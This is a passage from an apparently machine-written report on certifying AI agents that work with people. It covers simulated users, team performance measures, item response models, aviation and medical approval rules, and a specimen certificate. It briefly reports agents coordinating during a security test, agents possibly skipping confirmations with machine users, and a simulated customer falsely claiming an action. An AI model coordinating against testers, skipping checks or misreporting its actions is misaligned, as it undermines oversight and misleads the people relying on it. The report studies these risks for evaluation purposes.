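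The agent's success rate is therefore a poor basis for choosing a simulator. In the telephone-support tasks, the agent had the same success rate, 94.7%, with two of the simulated customers, though one followed all its instructions in 73.7% of conversations and the other in only 47.4%.

These results depend on a language model's judgment of what the simulated customers did, and each simulator attempted each task only once. Jain and Sandhu also stress that they measured how well the simulators followed instructions, not how realistic they were. A simulator could follow every instruction and still be far more patient than any real customer, and a real customer breaks no rule by blurting out a telephone number.

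*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) proposes that a test's specification include the choice of simulator, its calibration against people and the sensitivity of the results. This is sensible, and it would stop a developer from choosing the most agreeable simulated customer without disclosing it. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing widely with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area to check whether the ranking of the agents and the main conclusions hold.

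In certification, simulation is most useful for finding failures. If an agent breaks a company's rules with a polite, well-informed simulated customer, testers can tell it has a problem without recruiting 59 people. Success with the same customer is much weaker evidence. A tester also cannot satisfy the sampling rule by asking one model to play 59 characters, because all 59 will share that model's tendencies.

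### When the user really is a machine

A simulated user is a stand-in only if the real user will be a person. Suppose a traveller sends a personal AI assistant to change a flight, and it negotiates with the airline's agent. The assistant is then the user, so any politeness or excessive detail is real user behaviour. In that case, the differences that Jain and Sandhu found roughly indicate how much an agent's results could vary with the machine using it, though only roughly, because their seven models were pretending to be human customers.

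Machine users are easier to cover in some ways. The tester can run the exact program that will use the agent as many times as necessary, and 1,000 sessions with one version are good evidence about every copy of that version with the same instructions. But 59 such copies count as only one user, and 59 different models may not be independent either if a few developers trained them in similar ways.

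Machines also fail in their own ways. In one of Jain and Sandhu's conversations, a simulated customer said it was turning off its phone's airplane mode but never did so. An agent that deals with machines should check what has happened instead of accepting the other side's account.

All-machine teams can look deceptively good, as the self-play cooks did with their own copies. But in one role in one of the 2019 kitchens, an agent did better with the model of a human than with a copy of itself. Success in an all-machine team therefore predicts little about success in a mixed one, and vice versa. Evidence from real work is scarce. Chen and colleagues report that an earlier review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous agents found that most took place in laboratories.

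A language-model agent might also treat a user differently if the user appears to be a machine, for instance by explaining less or skipping a confirmation that it would request from a person. Comparing simulated customers with real ones can't isolate this effect, because the two groups also write different messages. A better test would send the agent the same messages twice, labelled once as coming from a person and once as from a program. If the agent's actions change with the label, results from one kind of user don't transfer to the other, even when both send the same messages.

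Certifying agents one at a time becomes less informative when they can work together. An August 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes agents that coordinated during a security test. It implies that a certificate for a single agent does not cover what several may do together. A certifier who has approved 20 different agents separately still has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three to consider.

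## How is a team's performance measured, and how much of it belongs to the machine?

A tester has to decide what to measure and how much of the result to credit to the agent, whether the agent's partners are people, simulated customers or other agents. When a team does well, a buyer wants to know whether the agent was responsible or the people in the test would have done well with any agent.

### Four families of measures

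In the rescue team described at the start, a drone finds survivors, a robot carries them out and a medic treats them. A tester can measure the team's *result*, such as how many survivors receive treatment within an hour. The tester can also measure the team's *process*, which is how it communicates, coordinates and handles surprises. Examples are how long the robot waits for the drone's reports and whether the team changes its plan when a wall collapses. Measures of the *user's state* cover the medic's workload, awareness of the situation and trust in the machines. *Appropriate reliance* is how far the medic follows the robot's ranking of patients when the ranking is right and ignores it when it is wrong. In the doctor example, $c$ and $w$ measured this.

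The buyer ultimately wants the result, but one successful rescue is weak evidence about the next, since the drone may have happened to search the right corner first. The other measures are useful to a certifier if they help predict how the team will do in situations the test left out.

The framework that Wojton and colleagues proposed for defence testers in 2021 rests on this idea. It sorts measures by whom they describe and by whether they concern capability, interaction or performance:

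| | Team | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: what each brings to the task | Compatible knowledge of the mission, clear roles | Training, understanding of the machine, fitness | Sensors, programmed knowledge of the mission |
| Interaction: how they work during it | Shared awareness, trust, transfer of work | Attention, workload, trust | Awareness, monitoring of threats, use of resources |
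| Performance: what comes of it | Quality of joint decisions, timeliness | Errors, reliance | Errors, timeliness |

A tester can collect the measures in the "Team" column only while at least two members are actively working together. The framework treats people and machines in parallel, so a tester who assesses a medic's judgment should also assess the robot's decision-making algorithms.

Wojton and colleagues say the framework shows whether a team is effective in general, not just on the task testers observed. To support this strong claim, someone would have to score teams on one task, such as searching a collapsed building, and check whether the scores predict how the same teams do on another, such as responding to a flood.

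### What the US guidebooks ask testers to measure

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists 13 concepts that affect how well military users can work with an AI system. They come from the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. For each concept, the guidebook recommends something for testers to do. For example:

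- **Mental models:** find out what users believe about the system and whether those beliefs let them predict its behaviour.
- **Situational awareness:** use measures other than asking people how aware they are.
- **Trust and reliance:** measure trust in different conditions and compare it with the system's performance there.
- **Workload:** measure it in unusual conditions as well as normal ones, within safety limits.
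- **Emergence:** give people and machines time to interact freely, and follow up any unexpected behaviour.
- **Training:** test it on representative users, not on engineers, contractors or hand-picked "golden" crews.

According to the guidebook, trust is well calibrated when users' reliance matches the system's performance, so more trust isn't necessarily better. If a system works only in clear weather but users trust it just as much in fog, a tester should be worried. The guidebook also says that two of the concepts, emergence and the explanations an AI system gives, have no off-the-shelf measures, and that several others need new questionnaires.

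The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends different tests for different user roles. If a person approves each action, testers should focus on whether the interface lets that person make an informed decision. If the person only supervises, they should test whether the system detects anomalies and raises an alert, and whether the supervisor responds effectively. If nobody is involved during operation, they should check that the system stays within its commander's intent.

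This guidance is sensible, but the guidebook acknowledges its limits. The methods assume that human responses are predictable and carry over to other situations, which may not be true under stress. Validating the measures of awareness, role clarity and trust would take significant investment. Until they are validated, high scores on them can't replace evidence that the team achieves good results.

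### Rating scales for pilots and AI

Test pilots have long used the Cooper-Harper scale to turn their judgment of an aircraft's handling into a number. A pilot performs a set task and then answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the aircraft is controllable and whether adequate performance is possible with a tolerable workload. The answers lead to a rating from 1, which means excellent handling, to 10, which means the pilot will lose control during part of the task. The Bedford scale uses similar questions to rate workload.

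In Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025), Joslin, a former military and Federal Aviation Administration test pilot, explains that such scales have been used for decades in testing aircraft. They rate the human and the machine together, because the pilot's skill, alertness and strength affect the rating. He writes that no scale yet exists for testing aircraft with AI systems, and proposes one that rates each occasion on which the pilot has to step in:

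| What the pilot's action prevented | Pilot followed an existing procedure | Pilot improvised |
|---|---|---|
| Inconvenience only | 1 | 2 |
| Minor damage or injury | 3 | 4 |
| Major damage, serious injury or death | 5 | 6 |

A certifier could use the scale to see how much the pilot contributed to a good result. Suppose two aircraft each land safely 100 times, one without help and the other only because its pilot stepped in 30 times. Their landing records are the same, but the second aircraft depends heavily on its pilot.

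The ratings only rank interventions, so averaging them can mislead. Two interventions rated 1 and 6 have the same average as two rated 3 and 4, but only the first pair includes a possible disaster. Because a pilot can intervene needlessly or make things worse, Joslin wants testers to check whether each intervention was appropriate.

The opposite mistake, rating the AI too highly, is harder to find. The first question on the scale is whether the pilot intervened, so a pilot who doesn't notice a danger can make the AI look better than an attentive pilot would. Testers would have to review flights in which the pilot didn't intervene, too. They would also need ordinary pilots, since a test pilot may catch errors that a tired airline crew would miss.

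### Which measures predict the team's result?

Developers usually publish the accuracy an agent achieves when working alone. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) tested how well this predicts the accuracy of people using the agent. They took 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used benchmark. Two language models, GPT-4o and the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, each answered every question 50 times without human help. In the main study, 650 people recruited online each answered three questions alone and nine with help from one of the models, chosen at random.

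Across the questions, the correlation between the models' accuracy on their own and people's accuracy with them was only about 0.45, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Chance explains little of this shortfall, because it would have lowered the correlation only to about 0.9 if people using a model had been right as often as the model alone. When Chang and colleagues also accounted for how well people did on each question without AI, the correlation rose to between 0.55 and 0.63. Even at 0.63, separate tests of the humans and the AI account for only about 40% of the variation between questions in people's accuracy with AI ($0.63^2 \approx 0.40$).

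The separate tests also exaggerated the difference between the agents. On its own, GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama, but people using GPT-4o were only 9 points more accurate than people using Llama. In a version of the test where people first answered each question themselves, the gap was 5 points.

The gap between a model's accuracy alone and its team's accuracy also depended on how the researchers tested the model. The gap averaged 21 points when the model had to reply with a single letter, as in many published benchmarks, and 10 points when it could answer freely. A certifier who can't run a test with users should at least let the agent answer as it would in practice.

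Measures of the user's state have less support as evidence of team performance. For example, the airport officers who trusted the high-scoring version of Facewise more were not significantly more accurate with it. Reliance is more closely linked to the team's result, as the doctor example showed, but only for the cases tested. A doctor who is selective about following advice on fractures may not be so with tumours.

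To measure reliance, a tester needs users to give an answer before they see the AI's, but answering first may make them less willing to follow the AI. It would be safer to include a second group that sees the AI's answer immediately, as Chang and colleagues did.

### Testing every agent with every user group

None of these measures, by itself, separates the agent's contribution from the user's. The simplest way to do that is a crossed design, in which every agent works with every user group on the same tasks. Suppose that two agents get these average scores out of 100 (the figures are invented):

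| | Novices | Experts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 70 | 92 | 81 |
| Agent B | 80 | 85 | 82.5 |

Agent B is better for novices and agent A is better for experts, so their ranking depends on the user. B has the higher average only because both groups are given equal weight. If more than 59% of the users are experts, A has the higher average.

A tester can divide each score into four parts:

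$$V(a,u) = \text{overall average} + \text{agent effect} + \text{user effect} + \text{interaction}.$$

The overall average is 81.75. Agent B's average is 0.75 points above that, so its effect is +0.75, and agent A's is −0.75. The experts' effect is +6.75 and the novices' is −6.75. For agent A with experts, the overall average and the two effects add up to $81.75 - 0.75 + 6.75 = 87.75$. The actual score is 92. The remaining 4.25 points are the agent-by-user interaction, which depends on the pairing and belongs to neither the agent nor the user alone.

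Here, the interaction is much larger than the agent effect, so it would be misleading to certify that one agent adds a fixed number of points whoever uses it. That claim would be accurate if every interaction were zero.

An interaction doesn't always change the ranking. If agent A scored 82 with novices instead of 70, it would be better than agent B for both groups, though by different amounts. A certifier who only has to enforce a minimum can ignore the ranking. With a minimum of 75 for each group's average, agent B passes with both groups, and agent A, with its actual score of 70, fails with novices.

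Detecting an interaction takes more people than comparing averages. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and a different group of 25 people takes part in each of the four combinations. The tester can measure the difference between the agents' averages to within about 6 points. Experts outscore novices by 22 points with A and by 5 with B, a difference of 17 points, which the tester can measure only to within about 12. Reducing that uncertainty to 6 points requires 100 people per combination, or 400 in all.

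A test needs fewer people if each person works with both agents, because the tester can compare each person's results across the two. The order of the agents should then be random, since someone who learns to check agent A's answers may go on to check agent B's more carefully.

### A model of solo and collaborative ability

A table of group averages is a crude way to divide up a result, because novices differ from each other and some tasks are harder than others. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, allows a more detailed division. It estimates each person's ability and each question's difficulty together, so people get more credit for answering hard questions correctly than easy ones.

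Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, extended this method to people working with AI. Their model separates a person's ability to solve problems alone from the ability to solve them with an AI. A simplified model with the same main parts, though not their full specification, has two equations. If $p$ is the chance that user $u$ answers question $i$ correctly, then

$$\text{alone:}\quad \log\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta_u - b_i$$

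$$\text{with agent } a\text{:}\quad \log\frac{p}{1-p} = \kappa_u + g_a - b_i.$$

Here $\theta_u$ is the user's solo ability, $\kappa_u$ is the user's collaborative ability, $b_i$ is the question's difficulty and $g_a$ is the agent's contribution. Both abilities are zero for an average user. The left side is the log odds of a correct answer, which is 0 when $p$ is 50% and about 1 when $p$ is 73%.

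Riedl and Weidmann applied their model to data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without AI. According to their project page, GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23. If an average user working alone would get half the questions right, these gains correspond to $g_a = 1.32$ for GPT-4o and $1.00$ for Llama.

The same contribution can produce very different gains in percentage points. With $g_a = 1.32$, an average user's chance rises from 50% to 79% on a medium question, but only from 90% to 97% on an easy one. The agent's contribution is the same in both cases, but the easy question leaves less room for improvement. In a crossed design, an agent may therefore seem to help novices more simply because experts were already near 100%. This effect may also partly explain why less able users gained most in this study. It can't explain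 the reversal between agents A and B, because stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change which agent scores higher in each group.

Riedl and Weidmann call the gains synergy, but the gains are those of people using AI over people alone, so in the terms used earlier they are augmentation. The distinction matters for these models because, on Chang and colleagues' mathematics questions, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone.

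### People who consider what the AI knows

Riedl and Weidmann found that the ability to work with an AI is different from the ability to work alone. People who were better at inferring and adapting to others' perspectives, which psychologists call theory of mind, did better with AI but not when working alone. With an AI, this ability might mean realising that the model has no access to a diagram and describing it, or noticing that the model has answered a different question from the one asked.

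The quality of the AI's replies also changed with how much perspective-taking the user showed from moment to moment. Even a score for the agent's own output therefore depends partly on the user. Caption Guidance, for example, saved better heart images for sonographers than for nurses.

Perspective-taking ability could be a more useful way for certifiers to group users than years of experience, which did not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI. But the finding is a correlation, so it doesn't show that training people in perspective-taking would improve their results. A hospital would also have to test its staff for this ability, as it would for personality.

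### The contribution that belongs to neither

Riedl and Rosas (2026) returned to these results in October in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*. Riedl is an author of both papers, so the second is not an independent check. Riedl and Rosas divide the information that a human and an AI have about the right answer into four kinds: what only the human has, what only the AI has, what both have, and what is available only from the two together. For example, an encrypted message and its key reveal the text only when combined. They reserve the word "synergy" for this last kind, so a team can have synergy in their sense and still be less accurate than the AI alone.

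They argue that some of the improvement was of this last kind, by ruling out the others:

1. It wasn't just the human's own knowledge, because a model with separate solo and collaborative abilities predicted the answers clearly better than a model with one ability.
2. It wasn't just the AI's knowledge, because people also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone (an estimated effect of 0.80, with an interval from 0.59 to 1.01).
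3. It wasn't knowledge that both had, because on questions that were hard for both, neither had much to share.

The second step is the most interesting for certification because it suggests that users did more than copy the AI's answers. But people may do better on a second attempt even without an AI, so the comparison needs a group that answers the same questions twice without one.

Riedl and Rosas also report that people with the lowest level of theory of mind got no benefit from the AI. The estimate is −0.07, but its interval runs from −0.84 to 0.70, so these people might have benefited considerably or been harmed.

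Their paper also clarifies an important assumption. In the second equation, $g_a$ is the same for every user, so the agent that is better for one user is better for all of them. The equation therefore can't produce the reversal between agents A and B. To allow it, the model needs another term, $\gamma_{ua}$, for how well a particular user and agent suit each other:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \kappa_u + g_a + \gamma_{ua} - b_i.$$

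Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that a study can't estimate such a term if each person works with a single AI. Someone who does well with GPT-4o may be good at working with AI generally or may just suit GPT-4o, and only testing them with another agent can show which. They found that people's collaborative ability was similar on easy and hard questions. That supports adding ability and difficulty together, but it doesn't show that ability carries over from one agent to another.

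### Using the model for new users and tasks

If the simple equation were right, it would nearly separate the machine's contribution from the user's. Suppose a standard requires 75% accuracy on questions of medium difficulty ($b_i = 0$). To meet it, a user would need a collaborative ability of at least −0.22 with GPT-4o, which contributes 1.32, or at least 0.10 with Llama, which contributes 1.00. A certifier could measure the agent once, publish the threshold and let each employer test its own staff. If collaborative ability followed a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 (an invented figure), 59% of users would reach the threshold for GPT-4o and 46% the threshold for Llama.

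A certifier would first need evidence that users' collaborative ability carries over between agents. To get it, a sample of people would have to work with at least two agents, preferably ones that behave quite differently. If $\gamma_{ua}$ is large, a threshold measured with one agent doesn't apply to another. An agent that adapts to its user would be especially hard to fit into the model. Riedl and Rosas say their results come from teams in which only the human adapts, whereas the co-pilot also adapts by learning when its pilot wants a warning.

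Measuring a new user's performance takes many tasks. If a user answers about 70% of nine questions correctly, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 5 points takes more than 300 questions. A Bayesian model such as Riedl and Weidmann's can use fewer by assuming that the new user resembles the people already tested, but this assumption is least reliable for the unusual users a certifier most needs to identify.

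The tester needs a way to put new tasks on the same difficulty scale as the old ones, such as having the same people do some of each. Even then, someone who works well with an AI on physics questions may supervise a drone badly. The equation also requires separate tasks with right and wrong answers, and a two-hour flight is hard to divide into those.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that data from AI benchmarks often differs from the human test data for which the standard methods were designed. A study of 667 people resembles an ordinary human test in its number of users, but includes only two agents, too few to learn how agents in general vary. Both agents were released in 2024, and a newer one would need its own estimate of $g_a$.

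Campagner and colleagues raise a different objection, that Bayesian approaches model a team's joint performance without directly identifying the conditions for synergy. The item response model can estimate, for instance, that a team will be right 79% of the time, but a certifier would still have to look at individual decisions to learn whether users are correcting the agent's mistakes or overruling its good advice.

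The most convincing check would be to predict results for people, agents and tasks that the researchers did not use to fit the model. If the predictions held for the weakest users as well as on average, an employer could rely on a short test of its staff. Otherwise, it would have to test them with the agent they will use, on the work they will do.

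## What should the certificate state, and when does it stop holding?

A hospital that has tested its doctors with an agent knows how those teams performed at the time of the test. To turn the result into a certificate, a certifier must decide which claims to include, who may rely on them and what would make them out of date. Aviation, driving tests and defence research offer three models.

### Approving the equipment, then its installation

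The FAA approves many aircraft parts in two stages. It first publishes a minimum performance standard for a type of part, called a Technical Standard Order, and authorises manufacturers whose parts meet it. According to the FAA's *Technical Standard Orders (TSO)*, this authorisation lets a company make the part but not install it. Installation needs separate approval, which depends on showing that the part meets the requirements for a particular aircraft model.

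The approval of an installation on a large aeroplane already takes users into account. The US regulation *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* (eCFR) requires the applicant to show that qualified crew members trained to use the equipment can safely perform all the tasks it is meant for. This applies to each piece of equipment alone and in combination with the others. The equipment must behave predictably and let the crew intervene. As far as practicable, it must also help them manage errors reasonably expected in service, though not reckless or malicious acts or lapses of skill in manual flying. The FAA's guidance on the rule, *AC 25.1302-1* (2022), explains that even well-trained and alert crews make errors, and that equipment design influences some of them.

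A certifier could treat each deployment of an AI agent as an installation that needs its own approval. For the fracture agent in the earlier example, the manufacturer would first obtain approval for the component claim that the agent is right on 90% of scans. Each hospital would then have to show that its own doctors, in the role the hospital gives them, are right on 92% when they use the agent. A hospital that wanted the agent to clear scans without a doctor would need a new installation approval but could reuse the manufacturer's evidence about the agent. Buyers would also be less likely to misunderstand "certified independently of the user", because the agent's approval would state that it does not permit anyone to use the agent.

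The main difficulty is that a small hospital can't test 59 doctors. In aviation, requirements apply to an aircraft model, so the evidence doesn't have to be gathered again for every aircraft. A certifier could similarly define a type of workplace, such as emergency departments where doctors record their own answer before seeing the agent's, and let new hospitals rely on evidence from other workplaces of that type. But it is much harder to show that two hospitals' doctors are alike than that two aircraft are the same model.

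### Examining the person on a certified machine

Blasch and colleagues suggest a pattern like that of a driver's licence. The AI agent would first get a certificate covering its hardware and software together for a domain (a type of data and an application). An examiner would then assess the user working with the agent.

The examiner could then see when a doctor follows the fracture agent, but the exam needs many cases. Of 200 ordinary scans, the agent would misread only about 16 that the doctor would get right alone. If the doctor follows the agent on 40% of these, the margin of error is about 24 percentage points either way. The examiner could include more of the agent's mistakes, but that might make the doctor more watchful than at work, as with the errors planted for Maria.

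A driver's licence also covers nearly every ordinary car, because such cars respond to the same controls in much the same way. Two fracture agents can have the same accuracy and miss different fractures, so passing an exam with one is weaker evidence of competence with the other. A type rating, which permits a pilot to fly one type of aircraft, is therefore a better model. Under EASA's *Certification Specifications and Guidance Material for Operational Suitability Data (OSD) Flight Crew* (2021), aeroplanes with jet engines or a minimum crew of two need such a rating. The company applying for the aircraft's approval must also supply a minimum training syllabus that covers initial training, checks and recent experience.

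When a manufacturer changes an aircraft, EASA bases the minimum training for pilots on an evaluation of the differences. A certifier could do the same for an updated agent. If the new version makes the same kinds of mistake as the old one, a short course might be enough. Otherwise, users would take a new exam. Deciding which case applies would be harder than for an aircraft, because a doctor can't feel that a neural network has started to miss hairline fractures the way a test pilot can feel that the controls have become heavier.

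### Software or an operator?

Both patterns treat the agent as equipment. But an agent that drives a van does a driver's job, so a certifier could also examine it as a driver. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) compares the two approaches. Human operators such as pilots and nuclear plant staff qualify by passing tests and accumulating supervised hours, and they can lose their licence if they perform badly or become unfit for duty. Software qualifies by meeting standards for how engineers develop and test it.

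Lohn calls licensing AI as an operator a promising direction but favours software standards for now. Operator standards were written for humans and are hard to apply to AI. Human operators also differ from one another, so they are unlikely to all fail in the same way at once, but it is impractical to test each one in depth. A software flaw can affect every copy, but a tester can examine one copy thoroughly and apply the result to all.

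That argument is convincing as long as the copies stay identical. It is weaker for agents that learn from their users, such as the co-pilot that learned when to warn its pilot.

Software standards also require a level of reliability that AI struggles to reach. Lohn notes that the best image classifiers of 2020 still failed more than once in 100 uses. A system that processes ten images a second would have to be right 99.999997% of the time to fail no more than once in 1,000 hours, which is roughly the least demanding target in aviation. Newer models are more accurate, but an improvement from 99% to 99.9% would still fall far short of that target.

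Engineers can make a system more reliable than its parts by adding backups, restricting where it operates or giving a person the chance to intervene. If they rely on the user to intervene, the case for certifying the software depends partly on that user.

### Licences that widen as evidence accumulates

In *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) at the Institute for Defense Analyses proposed licensing machines because nobody can test a learning system exhaustively before it enters service. The licence would permit a system to carry out particular missions in particular environments, operating in a stated way. A team of people and machines could also hold a licence.

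The case for a licence consists of several "dependability cases", each with a claim, some evidence and an argument that connects them. For a drone, the claim "it will not crash into obstacles" might rest partly on a narrower claim that it can detect buildings in flight. Tate and colleagues list five types of evidence:

- properties that engineers have proved mathematically
- results of tests
- comparisons of the system's behaviour with predicted or ideal behaviour
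- earlier certification of related claims
- the system's record of operation in similar conditions

The comparisons need an independent standard of good behaviour, called a "normative oracle". It has three parts, which work like an answer key, a grader and a score. An oracle doesn't have to identify the best action in advance. For example, it is difficult to choose a route over rough ground, but anyone can see that the route was bad if the vehicle got stuck. For teamwork, the oracle may be a group of human experts.

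The licence then widens in stages. Tate and colleagues describe a reconnaissance drone that plans its own flights and has trouble with wind and obstacles:

| Stage | Wind | Terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Initial licence | Light | Flat |
| Two separate extensions | Stronger | Flat |
| | Light | Trees, buildings or utility poles |
| General licence | Stronger | Trees, buildings or utility poles |

The drone can enter service as soon as one of the narrower licences makes it useful, and its flights then provide evidence for the next licence. Licences can also be staged by the user's role, so a team might first get one for close human control and later one for a mode in which the machine acts mostly alone.

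*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) compares a similar strategy to the training of medical residents. The system starts with its least risky task, under supervision. While it works, it also records what it would have done in riskier tasks, and testers use these records to decide whether to give it more freedom.

This is a good way to learn about the agent, but it leaves out the user's reaction. If the drone records that it would have turned left, testers can judge whether the turn was sensible, but not whether an operator would have understood it or wrongly cancelled it. Each reduction in supervision also changes the operator's role, so it would need its own test with users.

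The 2016 paper proposes a licence but does not test it, and Tate and colleagues conclude that the methods of the time were insufficient for putting learning systems into service.

### A corridor for aerial refuelling

*A Framework for Airworthiness Certification of Autonomous Systems Within United States Naval Aviation* (Costello and Adams, 2023) describes a different way to limit what a system may do. It reports on a two-day meeting in June 2021, where specialists from the US armed forces, NASA, the FAA, industry and universities considered a hypothetical uncrewed aircraft. The aircraft refuels in flight by steering a probe into a drogue, a basket at the end of a tanker's fuel hose.

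Two programmes had already demonstrated such refuelling with limited human involvement, in 2006 and 2015. Both flew under interim clearances, which require many precautions and are not intended for general use. The group wanted a route to a permanent clearance.

It proposed a "corridor of autonomy", a defined volume of air behind the tanker. Inside the corridor, a neural network finds the drogue in camera images and the receiving aircraft steers towards it. A separate monitor with fixed rules tracks the positions of both aircraft and overrides the network if its output would take the receiving aircraft outside the corridor. The monitor always responds to the same input in the same way, so engineers can certify it under existing standards.

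The proposal is attractive because preventing a collision no longer depends on proving that the network is right. The corridor supports a claim about safety more than effectiveness, since the aircraft may still miss the drogue and go without fuel. The approach also works only where a simple rule can detect danger, as when a monitor measures the distance to a tanker. There is no comparable check for whether an agent has missed a fracture.

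The group assumed that no human would supervise the refuelling, which would avoid most of the difficulties with users. But it recommended human supervision as an additional protection. If the navy relied on that supervision, it would also have to test whether supervisors notice problems in time. The group also recommended that the network not learn in service until engineers are confident in how it learns.

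### Changes that end a certificate's validity

A certificate can stop being valid because the standard has changed or because the product no longer qualifies for it. The FAA treats these cases differently. If it cancels a standard, it issues no new authorisations under it, but manufacturers can go on making parts under existing ones. If it withdraws a manufacturer's authorisation, the manufacturer must stop production under it. An expiry date would prevent certificates for AI agents from staying valid indefinitely, which could be a problem because the tests behind them may soon be too weak.

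A certificate for a team can also become outdated without any change to the standard:

| Change | What may no longer be true | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | The agent's accuracy, and users' knowledge of its mistakes | The agent alone, then with users |
| New user group | The claim about the stated set of users | The agent with the new group |
| Changed role | The team's results in the old role | The team in the new role |
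| Loss of skill | Users' ability to correct the agent or manage without it | Users without the agent |
| Growing reliance | The balance between following and overruling the agent | Decisions on which user and agent disagreed |

A more accurate model also needs a new test with users, since the doctor in the fracture example stopped checking after such an update.

A change in the user's role can even raise the standard that the software has to meet. Lohn explains that ISO 26262, used in the car industry, sets assurance levels by how severe a failure would be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver can control it. For a life-threatening failure in a common situation, the software needs level B if the driver can easily control the failure, but level D, the strictest, if that is difficult or impossible. By Lohn's rough conversion, level D allows about a tenth as many failures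 per hour as level B. If Maria, the courier, starts sorting parcels instead of watching the road, the same software that was good enough at level B may no longer be.

A certificate can require notice when someone updates the model or trains a new group of users, because these changes are usually deliberate. Users can also lose skill or grow more reliant on the agent, but this happens gradually and people may not notice. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the decline, but the result is a good reason to test users periodically without the agent.

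A team's results can hide such a decline. Suppose the doctor in the fracture example loses skill, starts to follow the agent every time, or both. With the assumptions used earlier, the results are:

| | Doctor alone | Doctor with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| When certified | 80% | 93% |
| The doctor loses skill | 70% | 91.5% |
| The doctor always follows the agent | 80% | 90% |
| Both | 70% | 90% |

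If the doctor's skill falls by ten points, the team's accuracy falls by only 1.5 points. If the doctor always follows the agent, the team's accuracy doesn't fall at all, so a hospital that monitors only the team wouldn't discover the loss until the agent was out of service.

Tate and colleagues suggest checking a system again periodically, after particular events, or both. A growing gap between the system's decisions and the oracle's standard could trigger a "recall". In their companion volume, they conclude that most learning systems will need continuous certification. If a system behaves worse after learning, its developers may be able to restore the original version, but a hospital would have to retrain doctors who had picked up bad habits.

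A certificate should say what happens after each trigger, because suspending it may not be the best response. If the doctor always follows the agent, the team's accuracy is below the required 92%, but removing the agent would reduce it to 80%. Retraining with a deadline makes sense while the team is still better than the doctor alone. If the team is worse, use of the agent should stop at once.

### Planned updates and monitoring in medicine

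Repeating every test after every update would discourage manufacturers from improving their products. US law offers an alternative for medical devices in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022. A manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes. If the Food and Drug Administration approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. In guidance on such plans for AI, first finalised in December 2024, the agency recommends that they describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Caption Guidance, the heart ultrasound program, came with an early plan of this kind in 2020.

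For a team, the most important part of the plan is the tests it requires. If a plan requires only that a retrained network score well on stored images, an update could pass and still make doctors' decisions worse. A plan could allow testing the agent alone when users would not notice the change and the agent's pattern of errors stays much the same. It could require a test with users for all other changes.

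After a device is on the market, American manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. These reports are a poor way to detect growing reliance, because a doctor who accepts a wrong answer from a device that works as designed may see nothing to report. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on measuring how AI devices perform in real use, including what should trigger further assessment and how users affect performance over time.

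Under the EU's AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that learns in service don't require a new assessment if the provider specified them in advance and included them in the initial assessment. Providers must also collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, and organisations that use the system must monitor it. The high-risk duties have been postponed, so these provisions will take practical effect later.

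### A specimen certificate

This certificate for the invented fracture agent combines the three patterns. It separates evidence about the agent from evidence about its use, requires each doctor to pass an exam with the agent, and limits permission to the conditions tested. All the figures are invented but consistent with each other. For example, if doctors follow the agent in 90% of the disagreements where it is right, team accuracy falls below 92% when they also follow it in more than 52.5% of the disagreements where it is wrong, and the certificate requires action earlier, at 50%.

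| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Fracture agent, version 3.2, with fixed settings and no learning in service |
| Intended use | Wrist X-rays of adults in emergency departments |
| Users covered | Emergency doctors with at least one year's experience who have completed the training and passed an exam with version 3.2 |
| Users not covered | Nurses, students, patients and other programs |
| Role covered | The doctor records an answer, sees the agent's answer and makes the final decision |
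| Roles not covered | The agent clears scans alone, or the doctor reads only the scans it marks |
| Conditions | Two listed models of X-ray machine; day and evening shifts; no more than 12 scans an hour |
| Evidence about the agent | Right on 10,620 of 11,800 scans, or 90% (95% confidence interval 89.5% to 90.5%) |
| Evidence about the team | 59 randomly chosen eligible doctors each read 200 different scans; average accuracy with the agent 93% (92.3% to 93.7%), against a required 92% |
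| Evidence about individual doctors | All 59 scored at least 85% with the agent, so with 95% confidence fewer than 5% of eligible doctors would score lower on such a test |
| Reliance | In disagreements, doctors followed the agent 90% of the time when it was right and 40% when it was wrong |
| Doctors without the agent | 80% accuracy on average |
| Not shown | Performance on night shifts, on children or with other fracture agents |
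| Change approved in advance | Another model of X-ray machine, if the agent is right on at least 90% of 3,000 scans from it and misses the same kinds of fracture as before |
| Any other update | Test the agent again, then the team; version 3.2 stays in use until both pass |
| New user group or role | Not permitted until a team test with that group or in that role succeeds |
| Loss of skill | Test doctors without the agent every six months; if their average falls below 75%, retrain them and test the team again within 60 days |
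| Growing reliance | Every three months, audit 1,250 scans whose correct answers are known; if doctors follow the agent in more than 50% of disagreements when it is wrong, retrain them and repeat the audit within 60 days |
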